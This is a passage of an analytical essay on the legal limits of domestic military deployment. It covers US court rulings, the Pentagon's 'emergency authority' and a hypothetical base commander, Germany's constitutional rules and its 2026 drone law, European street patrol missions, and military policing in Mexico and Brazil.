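Much depends on what counts as a rebellion. In his June 2025 order, Breyer described one as violent and armed, organized, open, and directed against the government as a whole rather than a single law or policy. By that standard, even several hundred people throwing rocks at immigration agents are committing crimes but not rebelling. Somin reports that the appeals court also adopted a restrictive definition, which he supports. A looser definition would let a president treat most violent protests as rebellions, since protesters who fight federal agents are in some sense resisting the government.

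The ruling also counts against Gould's prediction, because a president failed the "colorable assessment" test in the same case that produced it. Gould was right that the test gives presidents a lot of room, but he underestimated what judges could do with it once they had a firm definition of "rebellion".

### Missions with a willing governor

If a governor cooperates, a president can avoid most of these disputes by using Guard members under Title 32, whom the Posse Comitatus Act does not bind. The administration did this in Memphis and New Orleans, with the agreement of the governors of Tennessee and Louisiana.

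The best legal argument for such missions comes from the text of section 502(f) of Title 32. It allows Guard members to support "operations or missions" that their unit undertakes at the request of the president or the secretary of defense, and it does not limit the kind of mission. There is also a good federalism argument. The state's elected governor has agreed to the mission and can end it, which makes it harder to object that the troops intrude on the state's control of its own policing, the usual complaint about federal troops.

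Critics reply that section 502 is mainly about training, as its heading, "Required drills and field exercises", suggests. They argue that it does not let presidents run police operations in any state whose governor supports them. Judge Jia Cobb accepted a version of this argument in November 2025, when she ruled that the administration probably lacked authority under section 502 to bring other states' Guard members into Washington, D.C., to deter crime. An appeals court suspended her ruling the next month, and both decisions were preliminary.

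The critics' reading of section 502 is plausible but not clearly right, because the words "operations or missions" are hard to read as covering only training. The governor's consent is a firmer limit. Tennessee's governor can agree to soldiers in Memphis but cannot agree for Illinois. Texas's governor supported sending Texas Guard members to Chicago, but Illinois objected, and the administration federalized the Texas troops.

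A governor may consent to a deployment that the city's mayor and most of its residents oppose. Their objection has no legal effect under the federal statute, although state law may give them grounds to sue.

### The power to protect federal property

If a governor refuses and no statute applies, the executive branch relies on the protective power it claims under the Constitution. Breyer rejected that claim in his Posse Comitatus Act ruling in the same lawsuit over Los Angeles.

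The strongest argument for the power is practical. If a crowd surrounded a federal building and the local police declined to help, it would be odd if the national government had an army but had to leave its employees trapped inside until Congress passed a law. The administration traces the power to the Constitution's Take Care Clause, which requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". It also argues, based on a Nixon-era Justice Department opinion, that guarding a building is not "executing the laws", so the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply.

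According to Just Security's summary, law professor Chris Mirasola responds that the Constitution does not give presidents this power. He adds that even if it once did, Congress has since displaced it with detailed statutes that assign protection to civilian agencies and limit military help. The federal employees in the example would therefore not depend on new legislation, because a civilian agency already has the job of protecting them. If that agency could not cope, the president could consider the Insurrection Act.

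The five-justice majority in *Trump v. Illinois* had a different objection, which was that the administration needed guarding federal property to count as executing the laws under Section 12406 but not under the Posse Comitatus Act. Section 12406 allows a president to call up the Guard to execute the laws, so it authorizes a call-up to guard federal property only if guarding counts as executing the laws. If it does, the Posse Comitatus Act also applies.

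Just Security extends this reasoning to the Take Care Clause, since a president can hardly cite a duty to execute the laws as authority for something that supposedly isn't executing them. This is a fair criticism of the administration's current position, but probably not a decisive one, because government lawyers could instead base the power on the president's general role as chief executive, and the Court did not decide whether the power exists. A president who sent only regular troops, without relying on section 12406, would also avoid the contradiction that the majority identified.

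However, the administration's earlier arguments to the Supreme Court would make it difficult for its lawyers to tell a court a few months later that a city needed the Marines. In defending its use of the Guard, the administration said that active-duty troops were less suited to protecting people and property in American cities. It argued that using them in Illinois could "significantly impede" the enforcement of immigration law, partly because their main job is to use lethal force against foreign enemies.

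### How much should judges defer to the president?

All of these limits depend on who decides whether the facts satisfy them. The administration argues first that only the president does. If courts can review that decision, it argues, they should defer substantially to the president's judgment and should not read "unable" so literally that a president has to wait for federal law enforcement to collapse.

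The main precedent for deference to the president is *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 Supreme Court case. Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia, disobeyed an order to report for duty in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and he argued that the president had no valid reason to call up the militia. The Court held that the decision belonged to the president. It reasoned that the militia would be useless against an invasion if every soldier could demand proof of an emergency before obeying.

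In June 2025, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that longstanding precedent on an earlier version of section 12406 required its review to be "highly deferential" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit*, 2025). There are also practical reasons to defer, since a president may have intelligence that a judge lacks, and a riot can do a great deal of damage while the case is argued.

*Martin v. Mott* is weaker support for judicial deference than it first appears, because it involved a foreign war and a private who disobeyed his superiors. When a governor sues over a deployment against protesters, no soldier has disobeyed, and the troops can keep following orders while a judge hears the case. The view that soldiers should not second-guess the president's reasons for a call-up is therefore consistent with having judges review those reasons.

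Braver (2026), a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, criticizes the Ninth Circuit's position on different grounds in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, published in the *Emory Law Journal*. He agrees that the Los Angeles federalization was illegal but thinks the judges were wrong to be so deferential in reaching that result. The judges cited the history of the domestic deployment statutes to support their deference, but Braver argues that this history weighs against it. His larger concern is the Insurrection Act, a much more powerful statute, because a court that applied the same "highly deferential" standard to it would leave a president with few limits.

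The earliest statute, the Militia Act of 1792, helps show why the history is open to dispute. A president could not call out the militia to enforce federal law until a Supreme Court justice or a federal district judge had notified him that the opposition was too powerful for the courts and marshals. Justice James Wilson gave that notice in 1794, before George Washington sent the militia against the Whiskey Rebellion, an uprising over a liquor tax in western Pennsylvania. Congress dropped the requirement the following year. Removing the need for a judge's approval before a deployment does not show that Congress wanted to prevent judges from reviewing one afterwards, though defenders of deference can read the change as a decision to trust the president.

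The wording of the current statutes also makes the argument for deference to the president strongest under section 252. That section begins "Whenever the President considers", which makes the president's own assessment part of the test. The argument is a good deal weaker under sections 253 and 12406, which state their conditions as facts, although section 253 leaves the choice of *measures* to the president.

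So far, even deferential courts have ruled against the administration when they found the facts or the legal definitions clearly against it. The Seventh Circuit gave the president "great deference" over Chicago but ruled against him, as the Ninth Circuit eventually did over Los Angeles. A deployment under the Insurrection Act would be harder to challenge, because phrases such as "impedes the course of justice" are vaguer than "rebellion" and give judges less basis for ruling against a president. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, concluded in Executive Functions' *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* that the administration still had options for using the military at home. According to Just Security, the Supreme Court's willingness to define "regular forces" suggests that it would also interpret the terms of the Insurrection Act. It might read them narrowly, but it could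 still accept a president's account of what was happening in the streets.

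## Can US commanders act against a disturbance without the president's order?

Under the Insurrection Act, the president decides whether to send troops against rioters. The Pentagon maintains that a military commander may make that decision alone in an extreme emergency. It calls this power "emergency authority" and sets it out in one paragraph of Directive 3025.18, *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010). The Pentagon last changed the directive in March 2018. *DoW Directives*, an official list, still showed that version as current in August 2026. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

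The paragraph grants commanders this authority, then prohibits federal forces from quelling civil disturbances unless the president has specifically authorized it or the emergency authority applies.

### When the authority applies

A commander can act without the president's order only if getting approval beforehand is "impossible", a word the directive doesn't define. If the president refuses, the commander has to accept that decision. A slow answer presumably doesn't make approval impossible. An older Army regulation advised that, with rapid communications available, a commander would be unlikely to have good grounds for acting without the Army's approval while the lines were still working. The current directive doesn't include this advice.

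Local authorities must also be "unable to control the situation". This covers police who are overwhelmed, but not police who deliberately hold back to avoid angering a crowd. The commander doesn't need a request from the mayor or the governor.

The disturbance must be "large-scale" and "unexpected". The directive sets no minimum number of people or size of area for "large-scale". The word "unexpected" fits with the condition about the president, because a commander who expected a riot would have had time to ask for orders. That word is harder to apply to a march that organizers announced weeks earlier and that turned violent on the day.

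The directive lets the commander act only "temporarily" but sets no limit in hours or days. A companion rule, the Department of Defense's Instruction 3025.21, *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013), allows a commander to take over functions of civil government if an extreme emergency makes that absolutely necessary. The commander must then do no more than the emergency requires and help civilian officials resume control as early as possible. The instruction's current version dates from 2019, according to the Department of War's *DoW Instructions*.

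The commander also needs one of two reasons to act. The first is public safety, which requires that military action be necessary both to prevent significant loss of life or wanton destruction of property and to restore public order and the working of government. The second is protecting federal property or federal functions. This is easier to satisfy because nobody's life has to be at risk, and because it applies whether the responsible authorities cannot give adequate protection or "decline" to. A police chief's refusal to post officers outside an immigration office might be enough.

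The directive's structure suggests that a commander must meet the other conditions even when federal property is threatened, since the property ground comes under the same opening words about an unreachable president and a large, unexpected disturbance. But the paragraph ends with a sentence that authorizes military force "when necessary to protect the Federal property or functions". Read alone, that sentence would give commanders a much wider power, close to the protective power that presidents claim.

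The directive gives all this to "Federal military commanders" and sets no minimum rank.

### Immediate response authority

Soldiers who help after a tornado or a factory explosion usually act under a different rule in the same directive, called "immediate response authority". Both rules let a commander act before Washington approves, and people sometimes confuse them.

| | Emergency authority | Immediate response authority |
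|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large, unexpected disturbance that local authorities cannot control, when the president's prior approval is impossible to get | A civil authority's request for help in imminently serious conditions, when there is no time to get approval from above |
| Permitted acts | Whatever is necessary to quell the disturbance, including arrests and searches | Saving lives, preventing suffering and limiting great property damage, without compelling civilians to do anything |
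| Time limit | "Temporarily", with no fixed period | Until the need ends, with a review no later than 72 hours after the request |
| Reporting | None stated in the paragraph | Immediate notice through the chain of command to the Pentagon's joint operations center |

The rule that lets soldiers use force on civilians thus has fewer procedural safeguards than the rule that lets them lend equipment. A commander who cannot reach the president may be unable to report to anyone else, but that would not explain why the paragraph doesn't require a report after communications are restored. Officials in Washington would probably learn of the action through ordinary military reporting, but neither they nor the commander would have to tell the public.

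### Where the power is supposed to come from

The fullest account of the legal argument is Mirasola's *Sovereignty, Article II, and the Military During Domestic Unrest* (2023). Mirasola, a former Pentagon lawyer, worked from War Department archives and from Justice Department memos he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Government lawyers tend to cite the Take Care Clause and the clause that gives the president executive power, but Mirasola calls these references a "red herring". In his reconstruction, the argument depends on sovereignty and necessity: a national government must be able to keep order in its own territory, so its officers must have the power to do so when nothing else will work.

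Necessity is also an old idea in the common law, the law that judges developed case by case. It can excuse an act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as pulling down a neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading. But the person who pulled down the house has to justify it afterwards, and the excuse does not give a fire brigade the power to grant itself standing permission to demolish houses.

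The Pentagon has put its claim in writing many times. In the 1970s, Campisi's *The Civil Disturbance Regulations* discussed law professor David Engdahl's criticism of the Nixon administration's rules. Engdahl objected to the claim in those rules that presidents had an inherent power to use military force to execute the law or protect federal property.

The emergency authority later entered federal regulations. In December 2008 the Pentagon proposed a rule on military help to civilian authorities that did not include this authority, and the public sent in 84 comments. The Pentagon added it after internal comments, and it appeared in the final version, the Federal Register's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2011). The Pentagon explained that the addition made the rule consistent with two of its directives and an earlier regulation, but this explanation does not identify where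 the power came from.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also defined the emergency authority, in the same words the directive still uses. The Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities* (2018) withdrew the 2011 rule in April 2018, but the directive remained as an internal policy document.

### San Francisco and the Capitol

The best-known use of the authority followed the San Francisco earthquake of 18 April 1906. The local garrison commander used the Army to police large parts of the city and, to a great extent, to run them. This is the strongest example for the Pentagon's view, because the disaster struck without warning and the city plainly needed help. It is a weaker precedent for commanders who act alone, since Mirasola describes the operation as under presidential direction. Using troops after an earthquake also raises less political suspicion than using them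 at a protest.

General William Walker commanded the District of Columbia's National Guard during the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later told senators he believed the emergency authority allowed him to send soldiers to expel the rioters without anyone else's direction, though he did not use it. Mirasola thinks Walker misapplied the policy, and the directive's wording supports that view. The president was in Washington and could be reached by telephone, so it would have been hard to argue that his approval was impossible to get.

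That result keeps officers from overruling the president, which they could do if the authority let a general act whenever the president failed to. It may seem perverse because Walker wanted to protect Congress, but the next general to try this might have a worse cause.

### Can a directive create an exception to the Act?

The Posse Comitatus Act permits soldiers to execute the laws only where the Constitution or an act of Congress has "expressly authorized" it. A Pentagon directive is neither, so it cannot supply that authorization.

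Commanders' emergency authority doesn't seem to come from a statute. Department of Defense Instruction 3025.21 lists the circumstances in which soldiers may take an active part in law enforcement, with separate entries for the emergency authority, the Insurrection Act and actions under "express statutory authority". If a statute supported the emergency authority, there would be little reason to list it separately.

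The Constitution also offers little support for commanders acting without the president's order. It mentions the suppression of riots and insurrections in Article I, which lets Congress provide for calling out the militia, and in Article IV, which promises the states protection against domestic violence when they ask for it. *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement* (Nunn 2024) argues that even a president has no express power to use troops at home without Congress. If so, it is difficult to see how a commander could have such a power.

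Sixteen of the 84 comments on the 2008 proposal objected that it violated the Act. The Pentagon answered in the Federal Register that lawyers at the departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security had reviewed the rule and found no violation, but it did not publish their reasoning. In reply to other comments, it stated that the rule "provides no new, separate, or independent authority" to anyone in the department. This reply helps the critics more than the Pentagon, because if the rule creates no power, the power must already exist, and the Pentagon did not identify its source. The Insurrection Act, which deals with riots more directly than the other statutes the rule cited, leaves the decision to the president.

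The government could make a better argument from history. Courts sometimes treat a long-standing practice as evidence of what an ambiguous part of the Constitution means, especially if Congress knew about it and let it continue. The Army has claimed some version of this authority for more than a century. Mirasola replies that the executive branch has misdescribed how Congress reacted. He also argues that a practice should count only if it and the legal reasons for it were well known at the time.

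He is partly right about secrecy. The rule was in the federal regulations for years, where any member of Congress could read it. The legal reasoning behind it was much harder to find, and he had to reconstruct it from archives and information requests. But even a well-known practice would have trouble meeting the Act's requirement of *express* authorization, because a power that lawyers infer from history is not express.

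A Pentagon rule can still acquire legal force through repetition. Courts now accept the military purpose doctrine, for example, but according to Mirasola's *The War on Drugs and Trump's Domestic Uses of the Military*, its only support when the Justice Department endorsed it in 1989 was the Pentagon's own regulations, none of which appeared to be older than the 1980s. The emergency authority has had less opportunity to develop this way because commanders rarely use it and courts rarely, if ever, examine it.

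The critics have the better reading of the law. The Pentagon's strongest argument is practical. Officers need to know before an emergency whether they may act when people are dying, and the hope that a jury will later accept a necessity defense may not be enough. That is a good reason for Congress to write a narrow exception, but it has not written one.

### A base commander cut off from Washington

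Suppose a colonel commands an Army base outside a mid-sized city. One evening, while the base's links to Washington are down, a riot spreads through the city centre. People are setting fire to shops, the police have retreated, and part of the crowd is moving towards a federal courthouse.

The colonel can act against anyone who breaks into the base, because commanders have a separate power to keep order on their own installations, including against civilians. The Justice Department reaffirmed this power in 1977 and 1980. The colonel can also send ambulances and water trucks under immediate response authority if the city's fire chief asks for them. Her soldiers may carry out the wounded but not push back the crowd.

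A commander who wants to send armed soldiers to clear the streets needs the emergency authority, and she has to judge for herself whether its conditions are met. She must decide whether she has tried every way of reaching the president, including a radio relay through another base, and whether the police have lost control or have withdrawn to regroup. The governor may already have called out the National Guard, which under Department of Defense policy has the primary responsibility for supporting local authorities in a disturbance. If the Guard is an hour away, waiting for it may be wiser than sending in combat troops, but the directive doesn't specify how long she must wait.

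Once soldiers are in the streets, their commander has to decide how many to use and what they may do. The Pentagon's standing rules on force still apply, but soldiers and police may interpret the same words differently. Nunn describes a call to a house during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, when someone fired a shotgun through a door and a police officer shouted "Cover me" to the Marines beside him. He wanted them to raise their weapons and be ready, but they took it as a request for suppressing fire and shot more than 200 bullets into the house, though nobody died.

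The colonel might prefer to watch the crowd with a drone. The directive forbids commanders to use military drones to support civilian authorities without the defense secretary's express approval, except for some search and rescue missions, and it does not permit armed drones at all. But the Department of Defense defines such support as help that someone has requested, so if nobody in the city asked for her soldiers, it is unclear whether the drone restrictions apply to her.

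At midnight the links come back. Approval is no longer impossible to get, so the colonel should report what she has done, ask for orders, and withdraw if the president does not authorize her to continue. These duties follow from the rule's purpose, but the paragraph does not state them. She might believe that the fires will start again if her soldiers leave, and the word "temporarily" is vague enough to let her keep them there while she waits for an answer.

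If prosecutors later accused her of violating the Posse Comitatus Act, she could cite the directive as evidence that she had not willfully broken the law, so the threat of prosecution may do little to restrain an officer who wants to intervene. Many officers have still been cautious. In 1981, according to Mirasola, Representative Harold Sawyer complained that lower-level commanders were reluctant to help police with drug cases because they feared prosecution under the Act. A colonel that cautious would probably keep her soldiers on the base for as long as she could, but a more eager one could have them downtown within an hour, and her superiors could not recall them until the communications links were restored.

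## How do European democracies limit soldiers at home, and why did street patrols last?

German law gives a colonel cut off from Berlin while a riot spreads outside her base no equivalent of the Pentagon's emergency authority. Soldiers may protect the base itself. Outside it, only the federal cabinet may send them against rioters, and only if the existence or democratic order of the country or one of its states is in danger and the police cannot cope.

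Other European democracies also leave the decision to civilians, but they differ over what soldiers may do once they are on the street.

| Country | Main source of law | Who authorises | Powers over civilians | Time limit | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Constitution, Articles 35 and 87a | Defence ministry at a state's request; cabinet for an insurgency or a disaster across several states | None when giving technical help; force only in a catastrophe or insurgency | Ends with the danger | No prior vote, but can end some deployments |
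| Britain | Common law and royal prerogative | Ministers, at a civil authority's request | Those of any citizen | None | No vote needed |
| France | Defence Code | Civilian authorities, by a formal "requisition" | Citizen's arrest; police rules on firearms since 2017 | Set in each requisition | No vote needed |
| Italy | A 2008 statute and its extensions | Interior and defence ministers; prefects assign the tasks | Identity checks and searches of people and vehicles | Set by statute, repeatedly extended | Votes on numbers and money |
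| Belgium | Police law and agreements between ministries | Cabinet | Those of any citizen | Short periods, renewable | No vote needed |

The table leaves out the French Gendarmerie and the Italian Carabinieri, which have military status but do ordinary police work with full police powers.

Britain has the least law on the subject. A soldier on a London street may, like anyone else, use reasonable force to prevent a crime, but has no special power to stop or search people. In Northern Ireland, where soldiers patrolled from 1969 to 2007, Parliament gave them powers of arrest and search through emergency statutes.

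### Germany's constitutional rule

Article 87a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows the armed forces to deploy for defence, and for other purposes only where the Basic Law "expressly" permits it. The Posse Comitatus Act uses the same word, but in Germany the courts have held the government to it. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) requires strict adherence to the text, which rules out an unwritten power like the one American presidents claim over federal property. Amending the Basic Law takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so an ordinary majority cannot loosen the rule.

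The text permits three kinds of help at home. Under Article 35(1), soldiers may give any authority technical assistance, such as radar data or transport, as long as they do not coerce anyone. Under Article 35(2) and (3), they may support the police in a natural disaster or an "especially grave accident". Article 87a(4) covers insurgency and lets soldiers protect civilian property and fight organized insurgents who carry military weapons.

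According to the Court, soldiers go beyond technical help and count as deployed when their presence serves to threaten or intimidate, whether or not anyone fires a shot. Under that test, the "show of presence" at MacArthur Park in Los Angeles would have needed a constitutional basis in Germany even if the soldiers had never left their vehicles.

In 2005 Germany's parliament authorized the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners that attackers meant to use as weapons. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck the power down. The Court's summary, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), gives two separate reasons. Article 35 did not allow soldiers to use specifically military weapons, and killing the passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere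 objects, which violates human dignity. The second reason did not apply to a pilotless aircraft or to one with only attackers on board.

Despite the ruling, the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said in 2007 that he would still give the order in an extreme emergency, and the head of an association of fighter pilots advised its members to refuse. German soldiers do not have to obey orders that violate human dignity, so the pilots had a good legal case for refusing as well as a moral one.

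The Court's two panels, called senates, later disagreed about military weapons, and the full Court settled the matter in 2012. It now allowed them under Article 35, but only as a last resort against an event "on a catastrophic scale". The disaster must already be under way and the harm imminent. It isn't enough that a state's police cannot manage. The Court also held that threats from a demonstrating crowd are not a grave accident, so a government cannot use the disaster clause to send soldiers to a protest that turns violent.

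If a disaster affects more than one state, the whole cabinet must approve the deployment, even when time is short. In *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the Federal Constitutional Court therefore voided a provision that let the defence minister decide alone in urgent cases. A hijacked aircraft can cross a state border in minutes, and a cabinet can hardly meet that fast. The judges accepted this drawback because the constitution gives the decision to the government as a whole and provides no substitute.

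These routes had hardly ever been used. In *Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (2025), the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, wrote that domestic deployments for disaster emergencies or defence had until then been "grey constitutional theory". The Bundeswehr had, however, provided technical help for decades.

### The 2026 drone law

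Unidentified drones over airports and power stations created pressure to change this system. Until 2026, the aviation security law allowed the air force to force an aircraft away, make it land or fire warning shots, but not to shoot down a drone. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), made two main changes. Soldiers may now use weapons or other means, such as jammers, against an unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. When a single state asks for help, the defence ministry now decides without first consulting the interior ministry, and can delegate the decision down its chain of command.

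According to the government's explanation of the bill, soldiers may fire at a drone only if the circumstances suggest that someone means to use it against human life or a critical installation, and if force is the only way to stop it. The examples include a drone attack on the crowd at a large event and one on a gas terminal.

The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill on 26 February 2026 with the votes of the governing parties and the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The upper house let it through a week later, according to the Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). Under the bill, the law would take effect the day after its promulgation, and by June the armed forces' web page *Rechtslage Inland* (Bundeswehr, 2026) described the gaps in the law as closed.

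Two opposition parties criticized the law for opposite reasons. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the interior committee's report, the Left party objects that the new power to use weapons clearly exceeds the constitution's limits, while the Greens complain that the bill changes almost nothing. The Greens seem closer to the truth, because an ordinary statute cannot lower the constitutional threshold, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages had pointed out months earlier. The law lets soldiers do more once a catastrophe is looming, but it doesn't let them shoot at a drone that is merely filming a harbour, and the faster procedure doesn't apply if the danger extends over several states.

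The Left had a better argument about equipment. It predicted that police forces would buy too few drone defences if they could count on the air force's, and would then depend on soldiers for work that is normally their own.

In August 2026 a drone carrying explosives entered the security area of Leipzig/Halle airport, and a cargo plane lightly struck what was probably a second one, according to ntv's *Dobrindt verdoppelt wohl Anti-Drohnen-Einheit der Bundespolizei* (2026). The interior minister reportedly responded by doubling the federal police's anti-drone unit. Others wanted to use the army. An expert quoted in Volmer's *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (2026) thought the police would be overwhelmed once drones were steered through fibre-optic cable, if not sooner. According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Günther* (2026), Daniel Günther, the premier of Schleswig-Holstein, considered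 amending the Basic Law.

Günther's reason, quoted on the aviation site aero.de in *Günter* (2026), was that one can hardly tell whether a drone is a foreign or a domestic threat. The distinction matters because a drone sent by a foreign state is a matter of defence, where the constitution leaves the armed forces largely free to act. The parliamentary researchers had raised the possibility of presuming defence in cases of doubt. Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung* ("When in doubt, everything is defence"), rejects both a wider reading of "defence" and an amendment, and argues that the existing law works if police and soldiers train together for such crises. Groh's caution seems right. A presumption of defence would let the government deploy the army because it was unsure what kind of threat it faced, much as the military purpose doctrine lets the American government avoid limits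 on its soldiers by choosing how to describe their mission.

### Four missions on the street

France, Belgium and Britain put soldiers on regular street patrol after the terrorist attacks of the 2010s, but Germany never did. Italy had soldiers patrolling its streets before the attacks.

| Mission | At the start | At the peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinelle (France) | About 10,000 in January 2015 | About 10,000, again after the November 2015 attacks | About 3,000 on patrol in 2025, with up to 7,000 more on call |
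| Vigilant Guardian (Belgium) | About 150 in January 2015 | About 1,800 in spring 2016 | Ended in September 2021 |
| Temperer (Britain) | Just under 1,000 in May 2017 | About 1,000, with several thousand more on call | Ended within about a week; briefly revived that September |
| Strade Sicure (Italy) | 3,000 in August 2008 | About 7,800 in 2020, during the pandemic | About 6,800 authorized for 2025 |

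Sentinelle began days after gunmen killed 17 people at the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*, a kosher supermarket and elsewhere in the Paris region. Soldiers had patrolled French railway stations since the 1990s, but never in such numbers. Sentinelle's soldiers guarded synagogues, schools and tourist sites, at first from fixed posts and later mostly on mobile patrols. They could not check papers or search bags on their own authority. If they caught someone committing a serious crime, they could hold that person for the police, as any French citizen can. A February 2017 law let them use firearms under the same rules as the police, which cover some cases beyond self-defence, such as stopping a killer who is likely to kill again at once.

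The limits held even on 13 November 2015, when a Sentinelle patrol was outside the Bataclan concert hall as gunmen murdered people inside. Police officers later testified that they had asked the soldiers to shoot or lend their rifles, and that the soldiers said they had no orders to do so. Critics of the mission asked what the soldiers were for. Yet most laws on domestic deployment are meant to produce a force that waits for orders before it opens fire in a city.

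Belgian soldiers had similarly narrow powers, and relied on the police for anything beyond defending themselves and arresting people caught in the act. In Britain, soldiers took over guard duty at places such as Parliament so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. Italian soldiers have broader powers under the 2008 statute. They may identify people and search them and their cars on the spot, but they cannot conduct criminal investigations and must hand suspects over to the police.

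### Did the patrols work?

Nobody has measured whether the patrols deterred attacks. Governments sent soldiers to almost every place that seemed threatened, and did so just after attacks, so there is no good comparison between guarded and unguarded places. The missions were already running when Islamist attackers struck Brussels in March 2016 and Nice in July 2016, so the patrols did not stop all determined attackers, though they may have discouraged others.

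Soldiers did end some attacks. In June 2017, a soldier in Brussels Central station shot a man whose suitcase bomb had only partly exploded. That October, a soldier at Marseille's main station shot dead a man who had just killed two women.

The soldiers also drew attacks. A man stabbed three of them outside a Jewish centre in Nice in February 2015, others attacked patrols at the Louvre and Orly airport in early 2017, and that August a driver rammed a group in the Paris suburb of Levallois-Perret, injuring six. An attack on a patrol may have spared civilians, who are easier targets than armed soldiers, but only if the attacker would have struck anyway. The patrols may have given an attacker who mainly wanted to fight French soldiers the opportunity to do so.

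Élie Tenenbaum, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, doubted in *La Sentinelle égarée ?* (2016) that the mission justified the strain on the army. The clearest damage was to training. French soldiers averaged about 64 days of operational training in 2015, against a target of 90, and the average recovered only slowly over the next two years. Morale also wore down because many soldiers slept in makeshift quarters and patrols often came soon after tours abroad. The historian Kenneth Lasoen described similar harm to the Belgian army's readiness in *War of Nerves* (2019). The strain was probably greater in Belgium, whose smaller army had fewer units to rotate.

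A French parliamentary inquiry into the 2015 attacks questioned how much security the patrols added and recommended reducing them. In 2022 France's Court of Auditors urged the government to plan for handing the work back to police and gendarmes. But the patrols continued, and troop numbers rose again for the 2024 Paris Olympics.

### Why temporary missions kept going

The governments had a reasonable case for using soldiers. After the January 2015 attacks, France needed thousands of armed guards within days, and no police force keeps that many officers in reserve. Soldiers reassured many people who were frightened to take a train or send a child to a Jewish school. They could arrive quickly at a shooting, and every soldier on guard duty freed a police officer for investigation or arrests. French ministers reduced the permanent patrols over time and kept the rest of the force on call, which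 partly answers the complaint about training.

That case is strongest for the first months. Other pressures explain the years that followed. A minister who withdraws the soldiers will be blamed if an attack comes the next week, but keeping them unnecessarily carries no comparable political risk. The authorizations were also easy to renew. Belgium's cabinet extended the mission for short periods at a time, so it never had to defend a six-year deployment as a whole.

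Soldiers also look cheap because governments count only the extra cost. Italy's 2020 budget set aside about €150 million for 7,050 soldiers, or roughly €21,000 each on top of normal pay. France spent around €170 million extra on operations at home in 2015. A new police officer, by contrast, costs a full salary for decades. The army also stood to gain from the patrols. In 2015 the French government cancelled many planned job cuts and enlarged the army's deployable force from 66,000 to 77,000, partly to sustain Sentinelle.

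Once the soldiers were available, governments gave them other tasks. Italy's first law sent them mainly to fight street crime. Later they guarded the 2015 world's fair in Milan, watched for illegal waste burning near Naples, enforced pandemic rules and patrolled railway stations. In March 2019 France used troops from Sentinelle, its counterterrorism mission, to guard buildings in Paris during the "yellow vest" protests so that the police could face the demonstrators. The government promised that the soldiers would not police the crowd, but the general in command in Paris said they could open fire if lives were in danger. The French parliament had not voted to use the mission during protests, and French law did not require it to.

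Britain avoided most of this by tying Temperer to its highest terrorism alert, so the soldiers left when the alert fell. Withdrawal becomes hard after a few years, as it did in Belgium. The country lowered its threat level in January 2018, but soldiers remained until September 2021, partly because it first had to recruit and train a new federal police service to take over guard duties. In 2025 Belgian ministers proposed new joint patrols of soldiers and police in Brussels to combat drug gangs. That same year Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, wanted to gradually replace soldiers with police, but his cabinet colleague Matteo Salvini publicly opposed taking any of them off the streets.

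## What has happened in Latin America where armies police or claim to guard the constitution?

European governments sent soldiers to patrol alongside police forces that mostly worked. Many Latin American governments send soldiers because they doubt that their police do. Blair, Mendoza-Mora and Weintraub (2025), in *Mano dura*, list eleven countries in the region where the armed forces now play a prominent part in policing. (The title means "iron fist", a common name for harsh policies against crime.)

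Some of the region's armies have also claimed military guardianship, the right to settle constitutional conflicts between the president, the legislature and the courts as a power above these civilian branches. Guardianship differs from policing, in which soldiers carry out a government's orders, such as searching cars at a checkpoint.

### Mexico, Brazil and Ecuador

Mexico has gone furthest towards making military policing permanent. President Felipe Calderón sent the army against drug cartels in December 2006, and his successors kept it there. In 2019 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced the Federal Police with a National Guard, which, unlike the US National Guard, is a full-time national police force. The constitution defined it as civilian, although most of its members came from the army and navy. A transitional article also let the president use the armed forces for public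 security for five years, which Congress later extended to 2028.

In 2022 Mexico's Congress passed an ordinary statute that gave the defence ministry control of the National Guard. The Supreme Court struck down the transfer in April 2023 because the constitution required the Guard to be a civilian force. The governing coalition won a much larger majority in the 2024 elections and amended the constitution that September. The Guard now belongs to the defence ministry, its members are military personnel with police training, and a statute of July 2025 sets out how it works. Mexico's constitution, like Germany's, can be amended only by a two-thirds majority, but that requirement gave little protection once the governing coalition held such a majority.

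Brazil sends soldiers on temporary missions called "guarantee of law and order" operations. Under a 1999 statute, the president may order one when the ordinary police are unavailable or insufficient, and must limit it to a set area and period. A draft opinion by Supreme Court justice Luiz Fux (2024) lists missions from 2016 and 2017 in which soldiers guarded the Rio Olympics, kept order while officials counted votes, and worked in the prison system. The statute remains in force, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva used it for ports and airports in 2023 and for the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025.

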